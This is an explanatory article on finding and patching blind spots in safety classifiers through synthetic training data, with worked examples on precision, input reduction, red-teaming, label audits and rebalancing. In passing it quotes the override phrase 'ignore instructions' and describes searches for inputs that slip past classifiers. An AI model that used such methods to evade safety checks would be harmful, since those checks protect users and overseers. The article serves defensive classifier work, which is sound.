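# Fixing blind spots in safety classifiers with synthetic training data

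## Safety classifiers, their blind spots and the idea of a data patch

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text for whether it breaks a content policy, such as a rule against hate speech or against instructions for building weapons. Companies that run chatbots, forums and comment sections use these models because there is far more text than their staff could read. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and if those are skewed or incomplete, it can fail on a whole kind of input. For example, it may flag harmless sentences that mention a minority group, or pass a dangerous request because the wording is unusual. One remedy is to write new training examples that correct the skew and retrain the classifier with them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this remedy for OpenAI's moderation system.

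### From a text to a decision

A newspaper can use a classifier to screen the comments readers submit under its articles. The classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the comment is abusive. The newspaper chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. With a threshold of 0.7, the software holds a comment that scores 0.83 until a moderator has read it and publishes one that scores 0.2 immediately. The New York Times has used a moderation tool of this sort, in which scores from Perspective API, a service of Google's Jigsaw unit, assist human reviewers. Perspective API will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

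Many classifiers give a separate score for each category of harm. OpenAI's current moderation service has thirteen categories, and some of the boundaries between them are unintuitive. For example, hateful abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment rather than hate because chess players are not a protected group. Policy decisions like this one affect the labels a classifier learns from. A text is misclassified only relative to some policy, so two companies' classifiers can label the same sentence differently without either being faulty.

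The operator decides what to do after a classifier flags content. In its developer guide, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer, or intervening with the account that submitted it. It advises against blocking content automatically based on the scores, and warns that the classifier can flag even a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful material.

Safety classifiers screen both what users ask a language model and what the model answers. Markov and colleagues point out that developers also use them to filter training data for new models and to evaluate finished ones. Classifiers are seldom the only defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 account of how the company prepared its Astra model for release, describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse afterwards.

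### Counting the errors

Suppose the newspaper receives 10,000 comments and 100 of them break its policy. The base rate, which is the share of real traffic that breaks the policy, is then 1%. The invented counts below show one classifier's results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Forbidden comments flagged (of 100) | Acceptable comments flagged (of 9,900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
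|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 50% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 198 | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 990 | 95% | 10% | 9% |

Recall is the share of forbidden texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are forbidden. At the threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags 278 comments, of which 80 are forbidden and 198 are acceptable. Its precision is therefore 29%, and the moderator clears about seven of every ten comments in the queue.

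Accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. At a threshold of 0.7 it is 97.8%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 99%.

Precision is even lower when the base rate is lower. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. At a rate of 0.04%, 400 of a million prompts would include self-harm. With the recall and false-positive rate from the middle row, the classifier would flag 320 of those correctly and almost 20,000 other prompts wrongly, a precision of 1.6%.

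A low threshold catches more forbidden text but risks over-blocking, which means flagging acceptable texts often enough to harm legitimate use. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic set a wider safety margin for the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable at cyberattack tasks. The company accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some benign requests.

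Researchers also want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. One such measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Multiplying each gain in recall by the precision in that row of the table and adding the results gives a rough value of 0.50 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.15 × 0.09 ≈ 0.46. A classifier that scored texts at random would have an AUPRC near the base rate, here 0.01, and a perfect one would have 1.

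AUROC comes from a different plot, recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random forbidden text scores higher than a random acceptable one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Plotting the table's three rows and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.96. The same classifier looks nearly perfect on AUROC but mediocre on AUPRC because there are so many acceptable comments. The 198 false alarms are a small part of the 9,900 acceptable comments, but they are more than double the 80 correct flags. AUPRC is therefore more informative for rare categories, and Markov and colleagues use it to report their results.

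### Why classifiers learn shortcuts

A safety classifier learns to detect hate from labelled examples, not from a definition. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels, and the model can use any feature of the text that improves the match. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but fails on a cow at the beach. Most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, so it could get the right answer from the grass alone. A safety classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a surface feature, such as a word or a format, instead of the meaning it should detect.

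*The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, describes how this happens with text. It reports that attack examples in the training data are full of phrases such as "ignore instructions", while harmless examples with similar wording are scarce. The easiest way to reduce the training error is then to make the model respond to the phrase itself. If 95 of the 100 training texts that contain a phrase are attacks, a model that flags every text containing it is right about 95 of them, and the five harmless texts have little effect on training. But the phrase does not make a text an attack, so the trained model misses attacks that avoid it and refuses harmless texts that contain it.

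Topic words can cause the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, treats the keyword shortcut as a failure to design against and lists "chlorine gas", "malware", "suicide" and "firearm" as terms that could trigger it. Chemistry teachers, security engineers and counsellors need such words. A cue can also make a classifier too lenient. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) link one shortcut to training data in which almost every refusal of a harmful request was labelled harmless, so that the wording of a refusal came to signal safety.

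Ordinary testing does not expose this, because developers usually split one collection of texts at random into training and test sets, which then share the same skew. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy task in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned the positions, so it scored well on new images with the same arrangement but could only guess once the shapes changed corners. A bigger collection does not solve the problem by itself, since systematic biases persist in very large datasets.

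Earlier versions of OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled the text "black women." as hateful with high confidence, although it makes no claim about anyone. When OpenAI's staff tested the model by hand, they found that it gave high hate and violence scores to texts containing words that can refer to race, such as "black". Markov and colleagues give an example of the correct behaviour: the classifier should flag "I hate black people!" as hate, but not "I hate black cats!" In the 2022 version of their paper, they also report that the word "gay" raised the hate score and the word "her" raised the score for sexual content. They attribute these effects to social bias in the internet text they trained the model on.

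A blind spot is a kind of input that the classifier consistently gets wrong, often with high confidence. It differs from the scattered errors any classifier makes on borderline texts, and it is easy to miss in the averages. Suppose 30 of the newspaper's 9,900 acceptable comments mention Black women and the classifier flags all 30. The overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, but readers who write about Black women can no longer publish a comment without review. Markov and colleagues warn of false alarms that fall disproportionately on discussion of groups often targeted by hate.

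Moving the threshold is a poor fix because the problem is in how the classifier ranks texts, which a new threshold doesn't change. A harmless text like "black women." scores so high that any threshold that let it pass would also let through a good deal of real hate.

### Changing the data to change the model

Markov and colleagues trace the fault to the training distribution, meaning the mix of example types, and of labels within each type, that a classifier learns from. They write that if this mix is unbalanced, the model may over-generalise to anything in the format "X is hateful". They looked for overfitted phrases with a program that strips words from training texts, and by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs the classifier gets wrong. They then added synthetic examples to the training data to "patch the weakness", some generated by a language model and some curated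 by people.

A synthetic example here is a training text produced by a person, a template or a language model rather than collected from real use. A patch is a set of synthetic examples added to the training data to correct one identified weakness. If the phrase w appears in 95 attacks and 5 harmless texts, adding 90 harmless texts that contain it would make the counts equal. The phrase alone would then not help predict whether a text is an attack, so the classifier would have to learn some other feature that separates the two groups. OpenAI's patch for hateful content applied this idea by filling sentence templates with groups of people in some copies and objects in others.

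The main reason to write the texts instead of collecting them is that real traffic supplies too few. At a rate of 0.04%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts contains about four that include self-harm. OpenAI also collected real texts and used the classifier's scores to pick the ones most worth labelling, but this method can only choose among texts that users have already sent, so it finds little if hardly anyone has written about, for example, hating black cats.

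A data patch is less predictable than a software patch. An engineer can read a changed line of code and tell what it will do, but a data patch changes the training examples, and the classifier may not learn the intended rule from them.

Some of the methods in Markov and colleagues' 2022 paper were already known. The paper cites work going back to 2019 in which researchers found a model's weaknesses by attacking it and patched them in rounds. It is a useful starting point because it describes the search, the diagnosis and the synthetic data together, as parts of a moderation system in commercial use.

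The classifier they built was a small GPT language model whose final layer they replaced with eight output heads, one for each category or severe subcategory of harm. Many newer classifiers are larger language models fine-tuned for the task. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Meta that answers "safe" or "unsafe", with the probability of that first word serving as the score. Other classifiers are activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They need little extra computation because the language model computes those activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed them in Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic design that combines the two kinds,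 in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage that includes a fine-tuned language model.

All of these models still learn from labelled examples, so a skewed training distribution can cause errors in them, as it did in the 2022 classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists "targeted synthetic data generation" among the ways the company builds the training data for its moderation model, and refers developers to the 2022 paper for details.

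The work of patching a classifier runs through eight steps, often in several rounds:

1. Find a kind of input that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Diagnose the cause, usually a feature that coincides too often with one label in the training data.
3. Specify which examples are missing, with which labels, and how many to add.
4. Write them, by hand, from templates or with a language model.
5. Check that each text deserves its label and adds something new.
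6. Mix the new examples with the real data.
7. Retrain the classifier and set its threshold again.
8. Test it on fresh texts of the same kind, and on ordinary traffic in case the patch has done damage elsewhere.

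## Finding a weakness and its cause

Before writing new training examples, a developer needs to know which texts the classifier gets wrong and what in the existing training data causes the errors. The developer can delete words from a text to see which deletions lower its score. People or a language model can also search for texts that fool the classifier. Separately, the developer can check the training data for wrong labels. All of these methods can reveal failures, but new training examples fix only some of the possible causes.

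### Deleting words until the score falls

Input reduction starts with a text that the classifier flags. A program tries deleting each word in turn, keeps the deletion that leaves the highest score, and repeats until any further deletion would take the score below a cut-off. The classifier still flags the remaining words on their own. The table shows this process for an invented comment with a cut-off of 0.8.

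| Word deleted | Text that remains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | Immigrants are vermin and should leave | 0.97 |
| and | Immigrants are vermin should leave | 0.97 |
| should | Immigrants are vermin leave | 0.96 |
| leave | Immigrants are vermin | 0.96 |
| are | Immigrants vermin | 0.94 |
| vermin | Immigrants | 0.88 |

The classifier was right to flag this comment, but for a bad reason. At the last step, the program scored each of the two remaining words alone. "Vermin" scored only 0.62, below the 0.8 threshold, but the name of the group was enough for a flag by itself. The classifier will probably also flag "Immigrants opened a bakery here", which the developer can check by scoring that sentence. If the classifier had learned the policy, both single words would have scored below 0.8 and the reduction would have stopped at "Immigrants vermin".

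Markov and colleagues ran input reduction on the training data of OpenAI's moderation classifier, also with a cut-off of 0.8. The average text shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9, which is two or three words. They compared the leftovers with the output of other companies' moderation services and with keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were indeed unsafe. They reviewed the other 3% by hand and found three problems:

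- Irrelevant symbols appeared often. A full stop, for example, contributed to the score.
- Some leftovers were long and close to the original text, which hinted that the model had memorised training examples.
- The model coped badly with typos and disguised spellings. It reduced one insult, written with a space between each letter, to "e s".

The 97% figure is only moderately reassuring. A keyword list can show that a word is common in hateful text, but the word may be harmless elsewhere, and another company's classifier may share the same bias. OpenAI's testers still found shortcuts by hand in models for which this check was available. Input reduction also starts from high-scoring texts, so it is of little use for finding forbidden texts that the classifier misses.

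A deeper problem with reading the remaining words as an explanation is that they can make little sense to people. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied input reduction to a model that answers questions about a passage. It cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. People's accuracy on such questions fell from about 81% to 32% when they saw only the remaining words. Across the paper's three tasks, people who compared the reduced texts with randomly shortened versions of the same texts preferred each about half the time.

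Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Nobody had trained the model to be unsure about fragments, so it answered nonsense confidently. When they fine-tuned it to be less certain on reduced questions, the average number of words left after reduction grew from 2.27 to 4.97, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. A high score for a fragment may therefore come from how a model handles fragments and have little to do with how it handles whole sentences.

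The order of deletion matters too, because deleting one word can change the importance of the others. In one example from Feng and colleagues, "advertisement" went from the most important word in a question to the least important after a single deletion. Testing every word at every step is slow, and a text of 150 words can need over 11,000 scorings. Feng and colleagues instead used the model's gradients to estimate the importance of all the words at once, which chose the same words as the slower method in their experiments.

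A word left over after input reduction is best treated as a possible cause and tested in whole sentences. No single method seems to have replaced input reduction for large models, but much of the recent work compares whole texts from the start. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for instance, uses harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attacks. The classifier Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.65%, though that was only three prompts. Rising false alarms show that the words affect the classifier, without the need to interpret fragments.

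The same idea works for shortcuts that involve no particular word. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that screens a chatbot's answers as the chatbot writes them. The researchers tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one harmless and one harmful. An early version judged both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. It was basing its judgments mostly on the request, which was the same for both answers, rather than on the answer.

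Another approach is to train the classifier to name the words that make a prompt unsafe, as *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) does with annotated examples. A reviewer can read these words, but they are also predictions learned from annotations, and the classifier's verdict may depend on something else.

### People who attack the classifier

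OpenAI's staff red-team each new version of the moderation model before its release. Markov and colleagues report that, besides the false alarms on "black", the model gave high hate scores to texts containing "#". They attribute this to the academic datasets in the training mix, which supplied many short, hateful tweets. Since "#" is common in tweets, the model came to associate it with hate.

A developer who checked only a list of sensitive words would have missed this, because nobody would put "#" on it. The cause also lay in where the texts came from, so OpenAI adjusted the mix of text types it took from academic datasets as well as adding synthetic examples.

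One odd result isn't enough to establish a blind spot. Suppose a tester at the newspaper notices that the classifier has flagged "Lovely concert last night #jazz". She can add a hashtag to each of fifty harmless comments and compare their scores before and after. If most scores jump, the hashtag is the cause. If only the original comment scores high, she should look for another explanation.

Human testers are good at noticing something strange and following it up, but they can try only what occurs to them. Markov and colleagues also say that internal red-teaming with every new version does not scale. They planned a pipeline with a special interface for this testing.

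### Searching with a language model

A language model can produce thousands of test texts in the time a person needs for a few. Testers usually have it write texts on a topic, run them through the system being tested, and keep the ones that cause errors. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google. A language model divides a topic such as self-harm into three levels of increasingly narrow subtopics. It then finds published documents about them, extracts details such as the country and the social groups affected, and uses them to write realistic queries.

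Four chatbots failed on these queries up to five times as often as on queries that people had written. Going down to the third level of subtopics also produced significantly more failures than stopping at the second. This is good evidence that narrow, well-documented topics expose more errors than general ones, though most of the evidence concerns chatbots, not safety classifiers. A language model did the grading, and reviewers found errors in 60 of the 700 graded cases they checked.

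Rashid and colleagues also report serious deficiencies in three safety classifiers. For one measure, they calculate the share of queries that a classifier rates as safe and count every such rating as a failure. Some policies allow questions about self-harm if the chatbot answers them responsibly, so some of these failures may reflect a difference in policy.

Generating test texts finds failures but leaves their cause open. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model to propose the cause. It reads training texts without seeing their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a small test that a program can run, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The rest of the procedure narrows these suggestions down:

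1. A program checks whether each pattern goes with one label more often than chance would explain, and repeats the check on a separate part of the data.
2. It looks at texts where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier leans towards the usual label even here, the pattern stays on the list.
3. A language model rewrites some of the texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A second language model checks the meaning, and the program confirms that the pattern is gone.
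4. If the classifier's score for the associated label falls after the rewrite, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

On CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, this search produced ten patterns. Six contained words for identity groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups that the dataset marks, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search, which ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with toxicity, returned only insults and none of the eight groups. The rewrites lowered the toxicity scores for all ten patterns in both classifiers. In a stricter check, where the rewrite removed only the pattern being tested, one pattern failed on one of the classifiers.

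The rewriting step matters because a classifier may ignore a pattern that is strongly linked to a label. Ravuru and Srivastava found such a pattern in a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The pattern raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the training data, but neither classifier relied on it. A developer who had only counted labels would have written a patch for a weakness the classifiers did not have.

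Someone still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts. One of the ten patterns was derogatory language, which is close to what a toxicity classifier should detect. The method cannot find shortcuts that are hard to write as a simple test, such as topic or style. A rewrite can also change more than the pattern. In an audit of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept their correct label. Both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, are small by current standards, so it is unclear how well the method works on the large language models that many companies now use.

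A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none, however long it runs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) instead uses formal verification to check mathematically whether a classifier flags every point in a defined region of its internal representation. It tests three toxicity classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and finds points that they miss in every region it checks. This shows that failures are possible, but a point in a model's internal representation need not match any sentence that a person could write, so the result gives a developer little help in choosing new examples.

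### Checking the labels with half the data

Some apparent weaknesses come from mistakes in the labels. To find these mistakes, Markov and colleagues periodically split the training data into two halves and train a separate model on each. Each model then scores the half it did not train on, because it may have memorised wrong labels in its own half. The program flags texts where the prediction disagrees with the label. Auditors read a random sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the sample is mislabelled, annotators relabel all the flagged texts.

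Suppose the newspaper has 40,000 labelled comments and this procedure flags 1,000 of them. If auditors read 100 and find 34 wrong labels, the annotators go through all 1,000 and can expect to correct about 340. If the auditors find 20, the rule doesn't require relabelling, and about 200 wrong labels stay in the training data. The rule balances the work of relabelling against the harm of leaving errors in place.

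It is less clear how many wrong labels this catches. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tests a similar rule on scanned documents, where a review had found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of 40,000 test pages. The rule flagged every page where a model's prediction differed from the label. Depending on the model, it caught 23.5% to 38.4% of the bad labels, and 38.3% to 53.3% of the flagged pages had a bad label. These flags would pass OpenAI's 30% rule, but annotators who relabelled every flagged page would still miss more than 60% of the bad labels. The numbers may differ for hate speech, but a developer should not assume that the labels are clean after one such audit.

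Confident learning, a more refined method that *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) discusses, uses the model's predicted probabilities to estimate how often each label is mistakenly used in place of another. On the scanned documents, it estimated an error rate of 2.0 to 6.0%, well below the review's 11.8%. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) proposes another such method, an audit that needs only the final model and so avoids the extra rounds of training.

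All methods of this kind have trouble detecting mistakes that follow a rule. If annotators labelled every quoted slur as hateful, including those in news reports, both halves of the data contain the same mistake and both models learn it. Their predictions then match the wrong labels, so the program doesn't flag them. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models trained and validated on data with the same artificial errors still appeared to perform well when 25% of the labels were wrong.

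The opposite problem arises when the models have learned a shortcut and the labels are right. If the shortcut is a phrase, both models will probably score the few harmless texts that contain it as hateful, and the program will flag the examples that contradict the shortcut. An annotator who defers to the model would then remove the best evidence against the shortcut. This is a reason to leave the decision to people. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open safety classifiers, the Qwen Team instead uses models trained on one half of the data to revise the labels of the other half. The team reports that this reduces annotation errors, but any shortcut the models share could pass into the new labels.

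### From the failure to its cause

A developer with a list of failures should first group them, since each kind may have its own cause. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories partly so that its developers can see where errors concentrate. Lenin and colleagues sorted their later classifier's errors into groups such as harmless uses of words like "coke" and "shoot", answers that refuse at first and then comply, and very short answers.

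Each group of failures can then be checked against five common causes. Only the first two in the table call for a patch.

| Cause | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing kind of example | The training data contain few or no texts like the failures | Patch: add texts of that kind |
| Skewed label ratio | The training data contain many similar texts, nearly all with one label, and those labels are correct | Patch: add texts with the rarer label |
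| Wrong labels | Reviewers agree with one another but not with the labels on similar training texts | Correct the labels |
| Unclear policy | Reviewers who know the policy disagree with one another | Clarify the policy, then relabel |
| Badly set threshold | Errors lie close to the threshold and spread over many kinds of text, while forbidden texts still mostly score above acceptable ones | Move the threshold |

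Suppose the newspaper's classifier flags harmless comments about boxing, such as "He'll knock him out on Saturday". Most of them score above 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.7, so the threshold is unlikely to be at fault. Three moderators read fifty of the comments and agree that nearly all are acceptable, so the policy is clear enough. The developer then searches the training data for comments about boxing. If there are only two, this kind of example is largely missing.

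If there are forty comments and thirty-six are labeled "abusive", someone needs to read those thirty-six. They may really be abusive, perhaps because the newspaper collected them during a bitter row between fans, in which case the label ratio is skewed. But they may be ordinary predictions about fights that a careless annotator mistook for threats. The newspaper should then correct the labels, because adding new harmless comments would leave the mislabeled ones in the data, and the classifier would learn from contradictory labels.

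Many apparent classifier errors come from wrong benchmark labels or disagreements about policy. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of their classifier. They judged 66.6% to be genuine model errors, 19.4% to be mistakes in the benchmark's labels and 18.1% to be disagreements about policy, with some errors in two groups. They excluded the mislabelled texts and the policy disagreements before writing new training data. Patching all 3,107 would have trained the classifier to repeat the labelling mistakes. The team judged the errors against its own policy, so another company might divide them differently.

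A safety classifier can have a blind spot because its training data has a skewed ratio of labels or lacks a kind of text. The ratio is skewed if, for example, nearly all the training texts with a "#" are hateful, and a kind is missing if no training text is a comment in Welsh. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) deliberately creates both faults in the training data of language models. In one set-up, the correct answers always include an irrelevant feature, such as a date, and the wrong answers never do. In another, the correct answers cover only a narrow range, such as the numbers from 1 to 5. When OpenAI's classifier wrongly treated "all immigrants" as hateful, Markov and colleagues suspected a skewed ratio after counting the labels of the training texts that contained the phrase.

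A misleading feature is harder to find by counting when it is not a word. *The Autonomy Tax* describes training data in which malicious instructions usually come at the end of the input, where an agent's tools return their results. A model trained on this data can learn to treat any text there as suspicious, and a keyword search would not reveal the problem.

The diagnosis also affects what the patch should contain. In the first training set for *HaloGuard 2.0*, only 3,122 of 144,721 harmful answers began with any harmless text, so the classifier could do well by judging the request and ignoring the answer. It needs harmless and harmful answers to the same request, so that the request doesn't help tell them apart. According to Lenin and colleagues, adding more harmless answers on sensitive topics does not fix the problem, even though the false alarms looked like ordinary over-blocking of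 those topics.

*Recognising an unclear policy.* When instructions are vague, annotators rely on their own judgement and label inconsistently. OpenAI regularly reviewed the cases on which its annotators and auditors disagreed, and used them to add examples and sharper definitions to the instructions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic way to find such cases. The Qwen Team trained one model with a larger share of safe examples and another with a larger share of unsafe ones, then ran both on texts that neither had been trained on. The team labelled a text "controversial" if the two models classified it differently, and operators can choose whether to treat controversial texts as safe or unsafe.

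That experiment also shows why a threshold problem can look like a data problem. Training on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, instead of equal numbers, made the model more permissive, so it classified some borderline texts as safe instead of unsafe. Changing the balance of labels therefore has much the same effect as moving the threshold. If a classifier is too strict on borderline texts of every kind, moving the threshold takes less work than writing new examples.

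Some failures have none of these five causes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on 32,460 texts in fifteen categories of harm and concluded that the categories interfere with one another when one model has to learn them all. It proposes sending different threats to different specialised classifiers. If a patch for one category keeps worsening performance on another, the developer may need to change the model as well as the data.

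## Working out which examples are missing and how many to add

Once a developer has traced an error to a skewed label ratio, a short calculation gives a first estimate of how many examples to add. The calculation is less useful when a whole kind of text is missing, because there is no ratio to correct. The developer then has to decide how many kinds of text the patch should cover and how many examples of each the classifier needs.

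### The arithmetic of rebalancing

The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 of OpenAI's training texts. Of these, 17 were hateful and 4 were safe, a hateful share of 81%. Adding safe texts that contain the phrase lowers this share. Let p be the number of hateful texts, n the number of safe ones, r the hateful share the developer wants, and x the number of safe texts to add. After the patch, p of the p + n + x texts with the phrase are hateful, so

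p / (p + n + x) = r, and therefore x = p/r − p − n.

For a target of 50%, the developer needs 17/0.5 − 17 − 4 = 13 safe texts. For a target of 10%, the developer needs 17/0.1 − 17 − 4 = 149. A negative answer means that the phrase already appears in safe texts more often than the target requires, so the developer needs to add rn/(1 − r) − p hateful texts instead. For example, a phrase found in 2 hateful and 48 safe texts needs about three more hateful ones to reach 10%.

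The choice between 50% and 10% changes the size of the patch more than tenfold, so it needs a reason. One comes from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often each word or phrase occurs in hateful and in safe texts and treats each as a separate piece of evidence. To score a text, it starts with the odds that any text is hateful and multiplies them by a factor for each phrase in the text. If the training set has H hateful texts and S safe ones, the factor for a phrase is

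(p/H) / (n/S) = (p/n) / (H/S).

A factor above 1 raises the score, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged. The factor is 1 when p/n equals H/S, meaning the hateful share of texts with the phrase is the same as in the whole training set. The table shows what happens to "all immigrants" in an invented training set of 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them hateful.

| Safe texts added | Hateful share of texts with the phrase | Factor |
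|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 38 |
| 13 | 50% | 9 |
| 149 | 10% | 1.02 |

With equal counts, the phrase still multiplies the odds of hate by nine. Equal counts neutralise a phrase only if half of the whole training set is forbidden. (The last factor is slightly above 1 because the added texts lower the overall hateful share a little. About 152 texts would bring it to 1.)

The target should come from the training set, not from real traffic. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues found hateful content in 0.17% of randomly chosen texts from OpenAI's traffic. Using that rate as the target would require 9,979 safe texts with "all immigrants". The factor in the invented training set would then be about 0.03, making the phrase strong evidence that a text is safe.

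*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses the same condition to define an unbiased dataset: the label should be independent of which group a text mentions. The paper also gives counts for 159,686 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.6% of them toxic. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to these counts, with 9.6% as the target.

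| Word | Comments with the word | Toxic share | Non-toxic texts to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | about 4,320 |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | about 520 |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | about 410 |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | about 145 |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | about 140 |

"Black" is only slightly more common in toxic comments than chance would predict, but it needs almost as many new texts as "homosexual" because it appears so often. A developer who ranked words only by how often the comments containing them are toxic would put "Mexican" ahead of "black".

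The formula suits words that the policy treats as neutral, but not slurs. A slur is evidence of hate, even if people sometimes quote it harmlessly, and balancing it to the overall share would throw that evidence away.

### Why a neural network needs more than the right count

Naive Bayes weighs each phrase separately, but a neural network responds to combinations of words, which the formula doesn't account for. A developer could satisfy the formula with 149 copies of one safe sentence, but the network might then memorise that sentence and keep flagging every other text about "all immigrants".

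Some of the hateful texts among the original 21 used disguised spellings, such as "D3ath to all immigrants". Markov and colleagues wanted the model to take the disguised word into account, but a model that doesn't recognize "D3ath" has little evidence of hate except the name of the group. Adding safe texts about immigrants would weaken that cue without teaching the model the spelling, so it might begin to miss such threats. The patch probably needs examples of disguised spellings too.

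A network may also have learned an association before it sees any labelled data. OpenAI's classifier began as a GPT model, so it had already been trained on other text before it saw any labelled examples, however balanced. Markov and colleagues tried a balanced synthetic dataset made from templates and report that it did not fully eliminate the bias.

A developer can use the policy to decide what the new texts should look like. OpenAI's policy on hate lists two kinds of acceptable text: neutral statements that refer to a group's identity, and hateful speech in a context such as a quotation with commentary. "The new law covers all immigrants" is a neutral statement, while "The mayor apologised for calling all immigrants criminals" reports an insult. A patch of 149 neutral statements would reach the 10% target, but the classifier might still flag the sentence about the mayor.

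### An early test on Wikipedia comments

Google's Jigsaw unit tested rebalancing several years before OpenAI described its patches. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to train a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects short patterns of words. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

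They built their patch in four steps:

1. They listed 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments.
2. They grouped the comments by length, because toxic comments tended to be shorter and the network was sensitive to length.
3. For the most skewed terms, they calculated how many non-toxic texts of each length would bring the balance of labels into line with the dataset as a whole.
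4. They took those texts from Wikipedia articles, 4,620 in all, and assumed that they were non-toxic. Reviewers labelled 1,000 such texts and confirmed this for 99.5% of them.

Matching the lengths matters because, if every added text were long, the network could learn that long texts with the word "gay" are harmless and keep flagging short ones.

To check that any improvement came from the identity terms and not just from extra data, Dixon and colleagues trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts. They trained each model ten times and tested it on 31,866 ordinary comments and on 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity terms into templates. To get the spread shown in the table, take the gap between each term's error rate and the overall error rate, then add up the gaps. A lower spread means the model treats the terms more equally.

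| Model | AUROC, ordinary comments | AUROC, template sentences | Spread of false-positive rates | Spread of false-negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Random texts added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| Rebalanced | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

Dixon and colleagues print spreads ten times as large as those in the table, such as 74.13 for the original model's false positives. They probably added up all ten training runs, because no gap between two rates can exceed 1, so the total for 51 terms in a single run cannot exceed 51. Zhang and colleagues quote the figures at one tenth of the size, as the table does.

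Rebalancing cut the spread of false-positive rates across terms by 29% with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments, and the control model did not improve. The added texts amounted to 3.6% of the original training set, so this is decent evidence that a small, targeted addition can work. But the rates still differed between terms, and the template sentences were much simpler than real comments.

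The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the network was small and the list of terms was short. Members of the same team followed it with a large test set of real comments labelled for the groups they mention. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used this test set to look for subtler biases.

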